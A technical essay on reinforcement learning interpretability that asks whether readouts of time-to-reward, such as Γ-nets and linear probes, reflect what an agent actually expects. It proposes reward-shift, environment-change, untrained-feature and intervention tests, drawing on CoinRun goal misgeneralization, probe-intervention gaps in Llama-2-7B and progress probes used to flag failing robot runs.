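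*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) also fits one discount per neuron and inverts a linear system. Sousa's *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same experiment. The decoder takes 450 milliseconds of firing after an odour that predicts reward. It recovers the size of the reward as well as its time, using differences in how strongly individual neurons respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected. The decoded times correlated with when the mice began to lick in anticipation.

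The data for this readout are also limited. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, with at most six from any session. The decoded distribution therefore combines neurons from different animals and days. Five neurons had outlying discount estimates, which prompted a check of whether the number of delays a mouse had experienced affected the fits.

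Sousa also found that the neurons' discounts changed when the experiment dropped the shortest or longest delay. A decoder that used the earlier fits would then give the wrong times. For example, if −log γ rose by 10 per cent in every neuron, a reward would look 10 per cent further away than it is. The user of a discount-conditioned network sets γ directly, which avoids this error, but still has to check that the network's values are correct for that γ.

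## Judging whether a time estimate shows what the agent expects

A time estimate can be exactly correct without showing what the agent expects. Suppose an agent moves right whatever is on the screen, and its path leads to a reward 20 steps away. A network trained on recordings of its play could learn to output 20 at the start, although the agent predicts nothing.

### Three meanings of "expects"

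The claim that an agent expects reward in 20 steps can mean three different things:

- Outcome: reward will arrive in about 20 steps if the agent keeps acting as it does.
- Representation: the agent's network computes something that carries this delay, as a result of its training.
- Use: the agent's choices depend on that estimate, so a different estimate would lead to different choices.

Comparing a time estimate with Monte Carlo returns tests only whether the estimate matches what happens, not whether the agent acts on it. An agent can represent a delay that has no effect on its choices, or base its choices on a wrong estimate.

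### The Atari Γ-net as a readout trained afterwards

Sherstan and colleagues trained their Γ-nets on features recorded from already trained Rainbow agents, so changing a Γ-net's γ input changes its prediction but not the agent's next action.

The Γ-net is also large enough to work out a prediction itself. It has five fully connected layers with about 430,000 weights, and it learned from about 5 million steps of play. If the agent's features show where the player and the enemies are, the Γ-net can learn from the recorded rewards how long a hit usually takes. An accurate estimate therefore shows that the features contain enough information to predict reward, but not that the agent made the prediction.

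The agent's own output doesn't show the timing either, because it consists of action values at a single discount. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a drone that can collect either four coins worth 1 each, at delays 1 to 4, or a chest worth 4 at delay 4. At γ = 0.95, the routes have values of 3.52 and 3.26. These values are close, and a reader can't tell from them that one route gives its reward steadily and the other all at once.

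A quick check at the agent's own discount is to compare the agent's value estimate, the Γ-net's estimate and the average return for each saved state. Where the agent's estimate is wrong, the Γ-net's estimate should share the error if it reflects what the agent expects, but match the average return if it forecasts outcomes. Both estimates must use the same rewards, which matters in Atari games because DQN agents usually learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Sherstan and colleagues compared their Γ-net's estimates only with returns.

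If the policy also takes γ as input, as in the agent of Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, changing γ can change the next action. But that agent's policy and value are separate outputs, and the value affects the policy only through training, so the agent's choice of action need not depend on the value it outputs at that moment.

### Four tests

| Test | Result that fits a forecast of outcomes | Result that fits the agent's own estimate |
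|---|---|---|
| Shift the rewards in the recordings and retrain only the readout | The estimate moves by the full shift and the agent's choices stay the same | Retraining the readout also changes the agent's choices |
| Change the environment and retrain nothing | The estimate follows the new rewards | The estimate and the agent's behaviour both stay with the old rewards |
| Fit the same readout to untrained features | It is about as accurate | It is clearly less accurate |
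| Alter the activity that carries the estimate | Choices stay the same | Choices change in the predicted direction |

Comparison with untrained features tests whether the network has learned to represent the time estimate, and altering the network's activity tests whether it uses that estimate. Published examples of these tests on a value network or critic from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, though some may exist. The closest evidence comes from an older study of a critic and recent work on other kinds of network.

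### Shifting the rewards

We can record the delay-20 corridor and ten further steps in which nothing happens, move the reward in the recordings from delay 20 to delay 30, and train a fresh Γ-net on the result. The agent, its features and its actions stay the same, but the correct values at the start fall from 0.122 to 0.042 at γ = 0.9 and from 0.358 to 0.215 at γ = 0.95, and the log-slope readout gives 30 steps.

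If the new Γ-net learns these values, the same agent in the same state will have produced readings of 20 and 30. At most one of them can be what the agent expects, and the accuracy of the readouts can't show which. This result is almost certain in advance because the shift multiplies the value of every state in the corridor by γ¹⁰, and γ is already an input to the readout.

The readout might fail in the ten steps after the corridor, where it has to estimate how long ago the agent left. That would show that the features lack this information, but it wouldn't show what the agent expects.

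### Changing the environment without retraining

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this test on an agent's critic, the network that estimates values while the policy learns. In the game, CoinRun, the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed at random in test levels, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

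The critic made a similar mistake. Across 950 images, its value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Its output no longer matched the real rewards, but it still fitted what the agent had learned in training.

The agent's choices also conflicted with the critic's values. In another version of the game, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stayed there or come back. Instead, it walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The agent was trained with PPO, in which the critic helps train the policy but only the policy picks the actions. At least in this unfamiliar situation, the agent's choices did not depend on the critic's estimate.

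An outdated reading is harder to interpret when it comes from a readout trained afterwards. If the coin lay at the end of every recorded level, the readout would learn to link reward with the end of the level, whatever features it received. The tester therefore needs a second readout, trained on the same recordings but with features from a different network. If both readouts make the same error in the changed levels, the error probably comes from the recordings rather than the agent.

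The test also works only if the agent's false expectation is strong enough to detect. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels.

An agent can also have wrong expectations in an unchanged environment. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, recorded what agents expected during training. Their belief map stores the discounted number of future visits to each state and action. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map from the same transition, assuming the same next action. If the agent keeps both in tables that start at zero, the Q-value exactly equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward, throughout training.

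In a test on simplified blackjack, one agent had learned from a small, fixed set of experience. Its belief map overstated the chance of going bust on another card, and the agent stopped drawing too early. A simulation of its play would show only the early stopping, while the map also shows the mistaken belief behind it.

A Γ-net should match an agent's expectations more closely if it is trained alongside the agent, on the same transitions and with the agent's own next actions in its targets, than if it is trained afterwards. The match would not be exact, because the guarantee for belief maps does not hold for neural networks.

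Yau and colleagues also prove that one cannot tell from Q-values alone which future an agent expects when several policies are equally good. In their example, two routes both give a reward of 2 after the same number of steps, so only the route is hidden, not the timing. The proof therefore doesn't rule out reading times from an agent's own values at several discounts, though the Rainbow agents don't have such values.

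### Fitting the readout to untrained features

The tester passes the recorded screens through a network with the same design as the agent's but random weights, then trains an identical Γ-net on the resulting features. The play, the rewards and the correct answers stay the same. If this Γ-net is as accurate as the one trained on the agent's features, the accuracy of the original Γ-net did not depend on the agent's training.

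*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that a plausible explanation of a network may not depend on what the network learned. Researchers therefore have to check whether an explanation changes when the learned model does, and they have to check a plausible time estimate the same way.

Better results with the trained features are evidence that those features represent the delay. But training may only have made the positions of enemies easier to read, with the Γ-net computing the delay from them. A smaller readout is less able to do this, and a purely linear one needs features that already encode the delay almost directly.

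A simple readout can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used small readouts, called probes, to look for plans inside an agent. The probes found one concept in an agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban but barely detected it in another environment, so the researchers had to try a modified version of the concept.

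### Altering the activity that carries the estimate

Even a linear readout of trained features doesn't show that later layers use the information it extracts. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the principle for testing this: if a feature is a real cause of behaviour, changing it should change the behaviour predictably.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that what can be read from a network can differ greatly from what the network uses. They studied two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states, from which they read its estimate of the current state. The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, from which they read people's birth years.

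They looked for the relevant directions in the network's activity in three ways. Two used regression to predict the quantity from the activity, one without and one with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The third searched directly for directions that change the output as intended. They then changed the activity along each direction and measured how far the output was from what it should have become:

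| Network | Method | Error in reading the quantity | Error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Direct search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

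The most accurate readout was the worst guide to what the network uses. For Llama-2-7B, changing the activity along that readout's direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the network alone. Emneby and colleagues measured the reading errors on the same 8,000 prompts they used for fitting, so part of that readout's accuracy may be overfitting. Overfitting can't explain the result for the small transformer, whose data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

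Ordinary regression divides each direction's covariance with the target by the variance of the activity along that direction. Where the activity hardly varies, even a tiny covariance produces a large weight. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing, which keeps these weights small. Too large a constant also made the interventions less effective, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing its size by the effect of the interventions. Anyone fitting a linear time readout to a critic would face the same problem, though they did not study critics.

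The test is fairly simple to set up for the Atari agents, because the recorded layer feeds the agent's own output. Suppose an agent acting at γ = 0.95 faces the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at delay 2 and a reward of 3 at delay 10, and picks the later one. The tester finds the direction in the features that encodes the delay of the later reward. The tester then measures the activity along this direction in a recorded state where that reward is 25 steps away, and copies it into the features at the choice.

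If the agent's choice depends on this estimate, it should now value the late reward at 0.83, below the early reward's 0.90, and switch to the early one. With a delay of 15 steps, the late reward would be worth 1.39 and the agent should not switch. A change of equal size in a random direction should not produce this pattern.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. In Llama-2-7B, for example, ordinary regression missed a direction that did change the model's answers. According to the survey, the effects of such interventions also depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the change, so the tester should try several layers and strengths.

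### Agents that act on values at several horizons

Some recent agents are built to choose actions from values at several discounts, which partly answers whether agents use such values. The agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* keeps ten tables of action values, for discounts from 0.5 to 1, and weights them according to the state. Except when exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest weighted sum, so it acts on its horizon-specific values.

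The values should also describe the agent's own behaviour. As written, the update equations average every table's target over the actions of the agent's combined policy, so all the tables estimate the value of the same policy. However, the experiments measure the rewards the agent collects, not the accuracy of the tables.

It is less clear which horizon determines a given choice. In one task, the agent had to reach a jackpot worth 36 before it disappeared and could then collect eight rewards of 0.5. Ten runs with different seeds all learned to reach the jackpot. Of the nine whose weights are described, four gave most weight to one of the three discounts that had done best when used alone, and five favoured discounts that had done worse.

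The weights can be misleading about each head's influence because values at long horizons are usually larger. Suppose an agent combines heads at discounts of 0.8 and 0.95 to choose between an early and a late reward. The 0.8 head gives the early reward a value 0.32 higher, and the 0.95 head gives the late reward a value 0.89 higher. The agent takes the late reward until the weight on the 0.8 head passes about 74 per cent. A better test would be to remove one head from a trained agent and count how many of its choices change. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* reports no such test.

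The agent in *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) also picks actions from a weighted sum across horizons. It gives more weight to long horizons when one action is clearly better than the others. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, it needed 6.0 per cent fewer steps over all of training than the best agent with a single discount. The weight on the shortest horizon ranged from 0.03 to 0.54 across states.

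In this agent, however, each head learns by ordinary Q-learning, so it estimates values under the best policy. The agent uses these values to choose actions, but they can wrongly predict the rewards it will receive.

Towers and colleagues made the timing itself part of the agent's output. Their network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for everything later, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. To build it, they retrained existing DQN agents. With N = 25, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in one run on each of three games:

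| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,433 | 2,756 |

In one *Space Invaders* position, the network predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and in one *Breakout* position, every 15 steps. Towers and colleagues judge these predictions by whether they fit the rules of the games. The predictions also come from the retrained agents, not the originals, although the two have similar action values.

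Even in this design, the agent's choices depend only on the total of the predicted discounted rewards. If the network predicts a discounted reward of 0.5 at step 2 and nothing at step 10, swapping the two numbers changes the apparent time of the reward but not the choice. Timing affects the choice only because the predictions are already discounted. Changing a single prediction can therefore change behaviour only if it changes the total.

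Values at short horizons can also influence choices indirectly. In *Short-to-Long* (2026), networks that learn short-horizon values pass their features to a final network, and only that network supplies the action values. Removing the short-horizon outputs but keeping the features would leave the choices unchanged, so testing for this influence would require altering the features.

### When an accurate forecast is enough

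Someone who only wants to know when a game agent will next score can reasonably skip most of these tests. They can check the forecast directly against Monte Carlo returns, and it doesn't matter to them whether the agent computes the same number. An outside forecast can even be better than the agent's own estimate. In the changed CoinRun levels, the critic's values pointed to reward at the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, and they wrongly predicted where the agent would stop.

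Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, studied a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained a linear probe on the network's internal activity during successful runs to predict the fraction of the task's time remaining. During a new run, they compared the probe's estimate with the schedule of an average successful run and raised an alarm if the robot fell too far behind. On six real-robot tasks, the alarm score separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

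The alarm is useful whether or not the robot's movements depend on the probe's estimate, because an estimate that stops falling is enough to show that something has gone wrong. The alarm doesn't forecast when a failing robot will finish, since the probe learned only from runs that succeeded.

Relying on past behaviour becomes a weakness when the task changes. In the same study's simulations, two monitors that used only camera images had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on six tasks they had learned from. When the researchers trained them on three of the tasks and tested them on the other three, the scores fell to 0.67 and 0.66. Access to the policy's internal activity was not enough by itself to keep forecasts accurate on new tasks. A classifier that read this activity fell only from 0.93 to 0.90, but it had also learned from labelled failures. Another monitor of the same activity, trained without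 those labels, fell from 0.90 to 0.63.
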